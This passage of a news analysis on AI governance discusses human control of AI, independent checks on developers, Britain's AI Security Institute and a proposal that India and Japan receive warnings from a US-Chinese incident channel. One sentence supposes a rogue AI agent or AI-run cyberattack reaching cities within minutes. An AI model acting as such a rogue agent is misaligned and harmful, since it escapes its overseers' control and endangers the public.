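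Burnham, Modi, Xi and Bessent all endorse human control in some form, so a sentence about it would be easy to agree on but would change little. Independent checks would change more, because they would let other countries find out whether a developer is keeping its promises. Britain can help with these checks, as its AI Security Institute has already tested both American and Chinese models. The United States is the most likely obstacle, because the G20 works by consensus and Trump told foreign leaders at the Shenzhen summit that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

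In the meantime, India and Japan could at least ask to receive the warnings that pass through the US-Chinese incident channel. A rogue agent or an AI-run cyberattack could reach Mumbai or Osaka within minutes, and sharing a warning would put little burden on the two powers. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, whose members include India, Japan and Britain.
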